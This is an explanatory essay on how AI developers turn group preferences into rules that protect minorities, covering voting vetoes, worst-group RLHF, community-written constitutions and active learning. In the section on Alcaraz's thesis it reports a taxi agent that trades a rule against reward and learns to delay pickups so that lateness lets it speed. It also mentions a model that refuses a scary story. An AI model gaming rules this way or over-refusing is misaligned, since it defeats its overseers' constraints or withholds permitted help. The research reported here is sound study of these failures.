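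Such a veto doesn't help a small group much when there are few options. The transgender people who would forbid publication are 9% of the population, so they can block it only if they prefer more than 91% of the options to it. When the options are publishing the name, asking first and leaving the entry blank, they can prefer at most two of the three, or 67%, to publication. They could block their least preferred option only if there were at least twelve options.

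Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the coalition with the option's supporters instead of the whole electorate. If all 27% of people who oppose publication rank it last of the three options, the ratio is 0.27/0.73 ≈ 0.37. This exceeds the one-third needed to block the worst of three options, so the name stays out of the directory. The transgender opponents alone would have a ratio of 0.12 and would need allies outside their group. The approval-weighted rule also rejects any option that fewer than half the voters approve. It can reject every option, in which case an agent would have to stop and ask a person.

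They tested these rules on five datasets. In the one closest to AI safety, annotators ranked four AI responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark responses as unacceptable. For 50 of the 319 prompts, a rule that accepted every response with at least 50% approval let through one that the proportional veto would have blocked. The approval-weighted rule is designed so that this can't happen. It accepted about as many responses as the 50% rule, so at least in these data, the extra protection didn't require much more blocking.

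These vetoes let the system identify the coalition responsible for each ban. But they give power to any sufficiently large and cohesive group of objectors, whether or not its members would bear the harm.

### Training a language model for its worst-off group

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict the choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that this process averages over groups even if nobody intended it to. When one reward model fits everyone's choices, the probability it learns for preferring one response to another is

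p* = Σ_u η(u) p_u,

where p_u is the probability for group u and η(u) is the group's share of the data. This is the population average again.

The effect appeared in an experiment with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When two groups with different preferences were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, that accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

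*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a simulation with 60 raters. A pooled model was 56% accurate for the group labelled the majority and 40% to 41% accurate for two minorities, while separate models reached 64%, 69% and 73%. The simulation assigned 20 raters to each of the three groups, so this is weaker evidence about group size than it appears.

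Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to maximise the lowest group's average reward:

max_π min_u F_u(π).

Here π is the language model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives different responses, and F_u(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives to those responses. The full objective also penalizes π for moving too far from the original model.

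The method doesn't require group labels for the annotators. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest current reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 50 prompts. For one pair of groups, the new method won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on pooled data, with ten times as much from the majority as from the minority, won 55.1% by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With only 50 prompts, one such difference could be due to chance, but the minority did much worse under pooled training in all three pairs of groups tested.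 The majority lost little or nothing under the new method, perhaps because the groups wanted different styles that one response could combine. Compromise is harder when groups disagree about whether to publish a name.

The objective also falls short of a prohibition because F_u is an average over many prompts. If decisions about former names come up once in 100,000 tasks, publishing every such name lowers the group's score by at most 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model could serve transgender users well on average and still make a kind of decision that most of them would forbid. It's also unclear which group counts as worst off, because a reward model learned from pairwise choices captures only differences between scores. Adding a constant to one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but may change which group has the lowest score.

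### When the worst-off group has little data

Giving priority to a minority's reward model helps only if that model is accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the earlier work's film-review experiment, in which simulated groups disagreed about how positive and how concise a review should be. The 2024 method protected the smallest minorities least. The minority's average score fell from 0.673 when it made up 20% of the data to 0.590 when it made up 1%. A model trained with the groups' true preferences scored 0.808. The paper cites an error bound that helps explain the drop. The uncertainty in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices its members have made, so a quarter of the data means about twice the uncertainty.

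Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each group its own mixture of those features. The minority then only needs to supply enough data to estimate its mixture. In the film-review experiment, this raised the minority's score to 0.725 when its share was 20% and to 0.687 when its share was 1%.

The pattern was less regular when the groups disagreed about how fully a model should explain its answers to maths problems. The 2024 method's minority score was 0.239 at a 1% share, 0.137 at 5% and 0.317 at 15%. Shared features helped a great deal at shares of 10% or less, but did slightly worse than separate models at 15% and 20%. Shared features should help most when groups have something in common, as the groups in both experiments did. A model might learn something about former names from general attitudes to privacy, but it can't learn the specific objection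 from colleagues who have never had reason to think about such names.

Other researchers have tried to soften the worst-group objective. *MPO* (2025) contrasts it with methods that fix a weight for each group in advance, which are weighted averages. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, warn that always following the lowest score may be too conservative and limit overall performance. They build on a formula that covers both approaches:

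(1/α) log[(1/K) Σ_g exp(α r_g)],

where r_g is group g's reward. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest reward. If publishing the name earns 0.1 from transgender staff and 0.8 from everyone else, the combined reward is 0.45 at α = 0 and about 0.23 at α = −5, and it approaches 0.1 as α falls further.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) replaces the fixed α with weights that rise for groups the model has served badly so far. On opinion surveys, this improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28% compared with averaging, and usually kept overall alignment higher than using only the lowest group's score did. This helps with questions about opinions, but a large enough gain for other groups can still outweigh one group's objection.

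### What guarantees for every group can promise

A person can belong to several groups. A transgender employee may also be Black, over 60 or religious, and separate models trained for each of those groups would give her conflicting outputs. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that one policy can serve all such overlapping groups reasonably well.

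They measure success by distortion. Suppose that each user gets some value between 0 and 1 from each possible response. A group's distortion is

(average value from the best fixed policy for the group) / (average value from the learned policy),

where a fixed policy gives every user the same probabilities of receiving each response. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under the best such policy, and 2 means it gets half as much value. Some distortion is hard to avoid because choices between pairs show which response people prefer but say little about how strongly they prefer it.

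As the training data grow, the bound on every group's distortion approaches

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 1 the bound is about 1.08, and at β = 5 it is about 2.5, so a group could receive as little as 39% of the value it would get from its best fixed policy. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor when the available information about users reveals nothing about their preferences. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion can approach 1.

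The statistical error for a group depends on T × p, where T is the total number of comparisons and p is the group's share of users, so a group with 1% of users needs ten times as many total comparisons as a group with 10% to get the same accuracy. The total needed grows only slowly as more groups are added. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

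The guarantee relies on giving different users different outputs. This works for coffee recommendations but not for a directory the whole company reads, since leaving the former name out of the transgender employee's own copy wouldn't protect her. The guarantee also covers only groups of users, and the person harmed by a published name may never have used the agent. And because the guarantee concerns average value, it allows severe harm to a few members of a group if the others do well enough.

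### Defeating a rule with an argument

All of these rules count or weigh people, so a small group needs either a special weight or a veto. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an agent for which one relevant argument can decide whether a rule applies, however few people make it. The agent's conscience is a set of "avatars", each of which represents one stakeholder's arguments as explicit rules.

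In the main example, a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop briefly for customers, which defeats the ban. The avatar for law enforcement replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the company's argument and restores the ban. To settle such disputes, the system accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and neither wins, a ranking of the stakeholders decides. If the ranking doesn't settle it, the rule doesn't apply.

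For the directory, the rule might forbid publishing a first name that the employee hasn't confirmed. The personnel department could argue that the directory must be complete, which would defeat the rule. Transgender staff could reply that an unconfirmed name may reveal a transition, which would defeat the department's argument and restore the ban. Their reply would count just as much if only one employee made it. But if the department's argument also attacked theirs, the outcome would depend on how the developer had ranked the two stakeholders. If the dispute remained unresolved, the agent would be free to publish.

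The agent learns from this process by trial and error. For each action a in a situation s, it estimates two numbers: the future reward, Q_R(s, a), and the future violations, Q_V(s, a), where each violation counts as −1. It first discards every action except those with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of the rest. Alcaraz gives these values for the taxi when a customer is waiting near a parking space:

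| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h. If it instead subtracted a penalty of 30 for each violation, stopping would still be worth 70 and the agent would stop. Alcaraz argues against such penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh them. Keeping violations separate from reward makes the rule behave much more like a constraint, but not a full prohibition, because if every available action breaks a rule, the agent still chooses one.

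Alcaraz tested the agent in a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid, with two stakeholders and three rules. The agent learned to pick up and deliver passengers without breaking the rules, and one version earned the highest reward possible without a violation. Another version tolerated a small number of expected violations. With the tolerance set at one, it took a forbidden short cut across the pavement to earn more, so even a modest tolerance let the agent trade the rule off against reward.

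The strict agent also found a way around a rule. In one environment, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness could override the speed limit. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive faster. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to reduce it. If an urgent deadline overrode the rule about unconfirmed names, a directory agent might similarly put off the difficult entries until the deadline was close.

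Alcaraz suggests removing the avatars after training, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private, and reconnecting them if investigators need to explain an accident. The deployed agent then relies on what it learned about violations, with no separate filter to check each action. If its estimates start at zero, as they often do in this kind of learning, an action it never tried in training will look free of violations. An argument about former names can therefore protect the employee only if the training included cases that called for it.

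## Asking communities to write the rules

Annotators can object only to what a developer shows them, so rules that an algorithm infers from their labels can only summarise answers to questions the developer chose. Transgender staff who label directory entries can forbid publishing a former name, but they can't use a label to add that the agent also shouldn't forward old email threads signed with that name. Norm elicitation, which means asking people directly which rules an AI should follow, lets them add that rule. In its fullest form, people propose rules, argue about them and revise the wording.

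Developers have mostly written the rules for their own models. *Desired behaviors*, a review of how machine-learning researchers settled on ethical criteria, quotes a 2021 paper in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were "simple and memorable". Two projects published in 2024 asked other people instead, using nearly opposite methods.

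### STELA: rules from conversation

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked 44 people from four American communities which chatbot replies were inappropriate, and why. Twelve took part as women, twelve as Southeast Asians, eleven as African Americans and nine as Latina/o/x people. They met by video in eight groups, two per community, in 90-minute sessions.

First, four experts on identity-based abuse listed themes of hateful speech against the communities, such as calling Latino people "illegals". The researchers then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot, which produced hundreds of conversations per theme. For discussion in each session, they chose six to ten that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly hateful, and toned some down.

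Participants rated each reply on a seven-point scale before the session and explained their rating. A professional moderator then led the discussion, and participants rated the reply again afterwards. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session.

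Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They compared notes and merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38. Finally, four experts checked whether the rules for each community were clear and faithful to what its members had said.

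Some of the resulting rules are prohibitions. All four communities wanted the chatbot to avoid harmful stereotypes and assumptions about the user. Other rules came from one community only:

- Latina/o/x participants objected to the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants.
- African American participants didn't want the chatbot to infer race from skin colour.
- Southeast Asian participants would forbid denigrating language about a group's culture or customs.

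Many of the other rules require the AI to do something, such as cite reliable sources or give practical guidance, so they couldn't serve as an action filter by themselves.

Nobody voted on these rules. A single participant's comment could produce one, and the two researchers kept it even if only one of them had noted it. This helps preserve minority objections that a majority label would leave out. For example, 34% of transgender annotators would forbid listing everyone's pronouns, but the majority label among them didn't reflect that objection. If eleven transgender people discussed the listing, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of them opposed it (1 − 0.66¹¹). That person would still have to speak up on video, which people who haven't come out at work may be least willing to do.

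The drafting also changed what people had said. Participants in one of the women's sessions did not want the chatbot to make "too many assumptions" about the user. When the researchers merged this with similar rules from two other communities, it became close to an absolute ban on assuming any qualities the user had not stated. The experts checked the wording, but participants neither proposed rules themselves nor controlled the final text, and Bergman and colleagues say the process was not fully participatory.

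### How the communities' rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those developers had written for Claude, Llama 2 (Meta's open-weight model) and Sparrow (a research chatbot from DeepMind). They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table shows six of these categories, each as a share of all the category labels given to that set of rules.

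| Kind of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honesty about being an AI and its abilities | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Respect for human rights, including privacy | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Intellectual humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |

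The communities' interest in impartiality and humility fits what participants said. In one of the conversations they discussed, a chatbot tells a user from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry have made them ineligible for a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have said it couldn't determine this and referred the user to someone who could. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose own accounts are often dismissed may be especially sensitive to a machine that sounds overconfident.

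The low share of rules about harm is harder to interpret. The researchers had left out the worst conversations to spare participants, so participants had few occasions to demand a ban on them. No STELA rule fell into the category that includes privacy either, but discussions of ambiguous speech about women or African Americans offer little reason to mention personnel records. Claude's rules at the time did include a preference for responses with the least private information about other people, so the developer's list would have been the better starting point for the transgender employee in the directory example. These results are weak evidence of what the communities value, because the choice of conversations had already narrowed what they could object to.

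Bergman and colleagues also do not show whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules do. They compared the texts of the rules and report no results on how a model behaves when it follows them.

### Collective Constitutional AI: rules by public vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules that members of the public wrote and voted on. They matched their 1,002 participants to the American adult population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match them by race because the survey company didn't track it. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

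Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Before adding a statement, participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if fewer than 30 were available. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

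The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered out of scope, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything. That was sensible for a chatbot, but it means the exercise filtered out proposals about what an AI should do in the world. An agent that can send messages could follow or break such a rule.

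A representative sample also contains few members of a small group. If 1% of the participants were transgender, that would have been about ten people. One of the ten would have had to think of a rule about former names before anyone could vote on it. Statements received at most 139 votes each on average, so if Polis had distributed them evenly, only one or two of the ten would have voted on that rule.

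### A score that rewards agreement across clusters

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into clusters according to how they vote. The score for a statement s is the product, over all clusters g, of the probability that a random member of the cluster agrees with it:

GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s).

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the nonprofit that runs Polis, explains how the platform estimates each probability. If N_g members of a cluster have voted on the statement and A_g of them agreed, the estimate is

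(A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2).

The extra 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and they matter less as votes accumulate. If four people in a cluster have seen a statement and all four support it, the estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83. New statements therefore start at a disadvantage against popular old ones.

Multiplication gives every cluster the same influence, whatever its size, so one small, united cluster can keep a statement's score low even if everyone else supports it. The Computational Democracy Project presents this as protection against a tyranny of the majority. The table applies the formula to two clusters, ignoring the small correction for low vote counts.

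| Statement | Agreement in first cluster | Agreement in second cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that both clusters like | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| "Never publish a former name", if transgender staff are a cluster of their own | 90% | 20% | 0.18 |
| The same rule, if transgender staff are spread evenly over both clusters | 27% | 27% | 0.07 |
| "The agent may publish a former name", if transgender staff are a cluster of their own | 10% | 80% | 0.08 |

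The ban on former names does badly even in the second row, where the transgender cluster has as much influence as everyone else combined, because the formula lets each cluster veto any rule, including a prohibition. People who would lose only a little convenience can therefore block the ban, even though others would be harmed without it and have no way to force its adoption.

The last row suggests a repair, which is to have people vote on permissions and let the agent do only what scores well. Transgender staff could then block publication as easily as their colleagues can now block the ban, assuming that the 80% of colleagues who wouldn't forbid publication would vote to permit it. But someone would have to put every kind of action to a vote, and the agent would have to stop whenever it met one that nobody had thought to approve.

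Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. The lowest score they kept was 0.723, so even the rule with 80% support in both clusters would have been dropped. With two clusters, a statement needs about 85% support in each, or at least 80% in one if it has 90% in the other. Support for the ban outside the transgender cluster would therefore have to rise from 20% to 80%.

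Many colleagues might have no view on former names. They could vote "pass", but the formula divides agreements by all votes, including passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a vote against the rule.

### Opinion clusters are not affected groups

The second row of the table is also optimistic, because it depends on transgender people forming a cluster. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines a cluster as a set of participants who tend to agree with each other. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the software placed participants on a two-dimensional map based on all their votes, then divided them into two clusters, one nearly twice as large as the other. Most of the statements were about topics such as honesty, politeness and political balance, so a single vote about former names would hardly move anyone on the map. Transgender participants would probably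 end up among people who share their general outlook, which makes the third row more realistic.

Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming to speak for any group. Those are good reasons, but without that analysis their results can't show whether the overall vote excluded a rule that most members of a minority wanted.

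They do report low polarisation, and argue that this makes subgroups less likely to reject the outcome. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share of voters who agree and the share who disagree, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median was 0.25. But the index is also low when a small group is heavily outvoted. In the earlier example, transgender people made up 1% of the pool and total support for the ban was 2.9%. If all the other voters opposed the ban, the index would be about 0.06, close to the score for unanimity.

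Rules that protect minorities can still pass if most people already support them, and the vote seems to have favoured protections of this kind. The final list of 75 principles includes one on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and others against racism, sexism and invasions of privacy. It does not include one of the researchers' own starting statements, that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

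### What the public's rules did to a model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their rules, one with the public's list and one with Anthropic's. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks whichever of two responses to a prompt better satisfies a written principle. These choices replace some of the human choices used as training data in RLHF.

The method requires principles that compare responses, so the researchers reworded the public's statements. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. This rewording matters little for ideals, but it weakens prohibitions. The public had asked for an AI that is law-abiding, and the model learned to choose the response that is "as law abiding as possible". If both responses print an employee's former name, a comparison based on a privacy principle still favors one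 of them. Only two of the 75 principles, on self-harm and on unlawful acts, also specify which responses the model must not choose.

The two models performed almost identically on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. When raters compared the models for harm, the public model scored 0 and the other scored 22, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The paper labels this score as harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it's unclear which model the raters considered safer.

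The most encouraging result came from BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the gap was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues connect that larger gap to the principle on disabilities, which Anthropic's list didn't have. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the model without that principle. They also acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a model obeys its rules.

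One rule on the public's list, to choose the response that is "least scary", clearly had an unwelcome effect. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. Whoever proposed the rule may have been thinking of threats, or of AI in general. The voters saw a short statement with no examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of how a model behaves.

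Anthropic used at least one idea from the exercise outside the research model. In 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### Who keeps the final decision

Huang and colleagues let votes determine most of the list, although they chose the cut-off, merged similar statements and wrote the final wording. The public had less control in the largest recent exercise by a developer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI ran the study to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave.

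Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts, ranked four responses to each, gave reasons and wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't read or edit the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI looked for changes to the text that would resolve the disagreement. A reasoning model proposed and tested these changes in one version of the process, while in another a researcher drafted them after reading the participants' responses. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version had missed.

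OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting aside those it considered unworkable or wrong in principle. Its reviewers weighed risks that a participant looking at a single prompt couldn't see, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Such risks are a fair reason for a developer to keep some control. Bergman and colleagues likewise found that experts sometimes thought community rules conflicted with human rights or the law. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

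The exercise was a poor way for a minority to get a prohibition adopted. It focused on preferences that the whole crowd shared and left disagreements between participants for later research. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules, which users and outside developers can't override. A prohibition has to be at that level to hold, so public input had the least influence on the rules an affected group would most need.

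OpenAI said the next release of the Model Spec would include the adopted changes, so they could reach deployed models, but only after the company had approved them. In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms that would help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

Inviting a community also requires deciding who belongs to it. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to suggest prompts for image generators and judge the pictures. Participants were largely free to say what counted as a failure. But the researchers recruited them through universities, cultural institutions and personal contacts, required English and did not recruit by caste. They warn that the group may largely reflect urban, upper-class South Asia.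 Such a group might never propose a rule against demeaning images of an oppressed caste, or the proposal might come only from people the rule wouldn't protect.

Some affected groups already write and enforce their own rules. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied five Reddit forums where people recovering from opioid use support one another. Together the forums had 42 written rules, including rules against prescriptive guidance and against stigmatising others, and one forum had a rule encouraging members to disclose their use of AI. The members and their moderators decide the rules, and no developer has to approve them.

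Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4, by then an old model, answer posts from these forums, and used a second language model to judge the answers against the forums' rules and unwritten norms. About 35% of the answers broke the norm against directive guidance. The forums can delete an answer that breaks a rule, but they have no say in how a developer trains a model, so they can't protect a person who asks a chatbot the same question in private.

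### From a written rule to a blocked action

A rule in plain English has to become something a machine can apply. A developer can use it to generate training data or give it to a language model that serves as the action filter. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes what this takes for agents. Engineers have to determine the requirements that follow from a norm, validate them, implement them and verify that the agent complies.

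In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) automated a check of this kind for chatbots. For each written norm, they generated 40 test prompts. Some were designed to elicit a violation, others tested whether the model recognised the norm on its own, and a control set was unrelated to the norm. One language model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the response violated them. Measured violation rates ranged from 4% for a Claude model to 23% for a Gemini model. Cheng and colleagues say human experts still need to validate the automatic judgments, so some of those violations may be errors by the judging model.

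A filter for an agent's actions might work in the same way, though this is an extrapolation. Both steps would then have to succeed. Suppose the first model recognises 80% of the cases in which the rule on former names applies, and the second blocks 90% of those. The filter would stop 72% of the forbidden publications. The first step is probably weaker, because former names are hard to detect.

The wording of a rule matters at least as much as the mechanism. Suppose transgender staff consider three versions of their rule, and the agent applies each one literally.

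| What the agent is about to do | "Respect people's privacy" | "Never reveal that someone is transgender" | "Never publish a first name that the employee hasn't confirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the former name in her file | Probably permits, since directories contain names | Permits, unless the agent knows of her transition | Forbids |
| List both names because she asked for it | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
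| Forward an old email thread signed with the former name | Probably permits | Permits, unless the agent knows of her transition | Permits, since forwarding isn't publishing |

The first version would probably win a public vote, but it leaves the agent to decide what privacy covers. The second comes closest to the actual objection, but it fails when the agent doesn't know the relevant fact, and it wrongly bans an action the employee herself requested. The third works for the directory because someone has translated the objection into a fact the agent can check. However, it doesn't protect the email thread, where the harm would be the same.

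An AI can follow a rule fully and still go wrong if the rule was written for people. Members of the recovery forums expect those who offer support to share their own experience, which an AI doesn't have. Mittal and colleagues' reviewers also found answers that followed a norm but served the person badly, for instance by offering someone in distress too much validation.

Developers could attach a community's judgments to particular cases instead of relying on general phrases. CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, pairs each prompt with criteria that members of the public wrote for that prompt alone, stating what the model should do and avoid. These criteria leave much less to interpretation, but they cover only the cases in the dataset. Transgender staff would probably notice the gap in their third rule as soon as they heard about the email thread, but the developer would have to think to ask them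 before the agent forwards it.

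## Asking affected people about rare actions

Once a developer has thought of the old email thread, asking transgender staff about it takes a minute. The harder cases are the ones no developer has thought of. The obvious way to find them is to draw tasks at random and have people label them, but this is very slow. If an action arises once in every 10,000 cases, the chance that a sample of n cases misses it is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

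n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

A member of the affected group also has to see the case. If each case goes to five annotators chosen at random, and the group makes up 10% of annotators, the chance that at least one of the five belongs to the group is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer then needs about 73,000 cases, or 366,000 labels, for a 95% chance that at least one member sees the action. If the group makes up 1% of annotators, the developer needs about 611,000 cases. The developer would need ten times as many cases for decisions about former names, at the earlier rate of one in 100,000 tasks.

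All this work produces one label, which the other four annotators will usually outvote. The label is also weak evidence of what the group thinks. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that even comparing a community with outsiders hides the differences among its members.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Active learning replaces the random draw with active queries, which are questions the system selects because the answers would most improve its model. The system trains the model on the labels it has, scores every unlabelled case by how useful a label would be, asks a person about the highest-scoring cases, and retrains. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

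The simplest score is the model's uncertainty, according to Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*. If p is the model's probability that the right label is "forbid", its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. A more thorough score estimates how many errors the model would make after each possible answer, but that means retraining the model for every candidate question.

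Traditional active learning assumes that each case has one right answer and that the annotator knows it. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* how this fails when people disagree. If half of all annotators would forbid a type of action, an accurate model's entropy stays at 1 bit, so the system keeps asking about such actions long after it has learned that people are split. One remedy they describe is to predict how much annotators will disagree, then ask about the cases where that prediction differs most from the model's uncertainty. They also conclude that the system needs a rule for choosing which annotator to ask, because the answer depends on who gives it.

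### Choosing whom to ask

Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, developed several such rules. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Choose a batch of cases, either at random or by entropy.
2. For each case, choose one of the available annotators.
3. Collect that person's label and add it to the data.
4. Retrain the model to predict how annotators' labels will be divided.

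They compared four strategies for choosing the annotator:

- **Random** picks any available person.
- **Label minority** finds the label that is rarest in the data so far and picks the person who has used it most.
- **Semantic diversity** picks the person whose past cases least resemble the new one.
- **Representation diversity** describes people by the cases they have labelled and the labels they gave, then picks the person least like the other available annotators.

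None of these strategies uses demographic information, so none selects people because they belong to the affected group. In the directory data, "forbid" would be the rare label, so the label minority strategy would send each new case to whoever forbids most often. That person might be a transgender colleague or someone who forbids nearly everything. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that collecting labels this way can be overly sensitive to noise.

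They tested the strategies on a larger collection of DICES safety ratings, which covers 990 conversations with an average of 73 labels each. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the versions that chose cases by entropy. The "worst-off" are the 10% of annotators whose labels the model predicted least well.

| Who labelled the chosen cases | F1, majority label | F1, average annotator | F1, worst-off annotators | Labels saved |
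|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no active learning | 59.0 | 37.1 | 12.3 | – |
| Everyone | 46.2 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 0.1% |
| One person, random | 53.2 | 43.2 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| One person, label minority | 55.5 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 32.7% |
| One person, semantic diversity | 63.1 | 43.9 | 18.4 | 38.2% |
| One person, representation diversity | 58.9 | 43.1 | 16.9 | 30.0% |

Semantic diversity raised the worst-off score from 12.3 to 18.4 with 38% fewer labels. But choosing one annotator at random scored 16.7, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the right person. Label minority, the strategy that most directly targets unusual labels, did slightly worse than random choice. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. The DICES experiment also barely tested the choice of cases, because each batch was large enough to include every training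 conversation.

On hate speech, the model scored zero for the worst-off annotators under every strategy and when it trained on every label. The comments came from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, and annotators had rated how dehumanising each one was on a five-point scale. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute the zeros to high disagreement, since the model's preferred label never matched the worst-off annotators' labels. The strategies also had few annotators to choose from, because each comment had only about three labels.

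This may be partly because the test included so few labels from each person. About 8,000 people supplied about 150,000 labels, or 19 each, so only about two of each person's labels would fall in the test set. Someone with two ratings on a five-point scale can easily score zero by chance. The result is no evidence that active learning helped these dissenters, but it's a poor measure of how badly the model served them.

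A later paper, *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that chooses the questions and the respondents together. A language model estimates how much each question would reduce total uncertainty across the population, and a second network groups people by their characteristics and past answers. The system questions the person at the centre of each group and fills in everyone else's answers from those of similar people. On one American political survey, asking 10% of respondents per round improved predictions for the population by more than 12% in relative terms.

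This is an efficient way to learn what a population thinks, but it could easily miss an action that only a minority wants prohibited. A question that matters to 1% of people adds little to a sum over everyone, and a small group may have no cluster of its own. The system might then infer a transgender employee's view on using people's former names from the views of colleagues who resemble her in every other respect.

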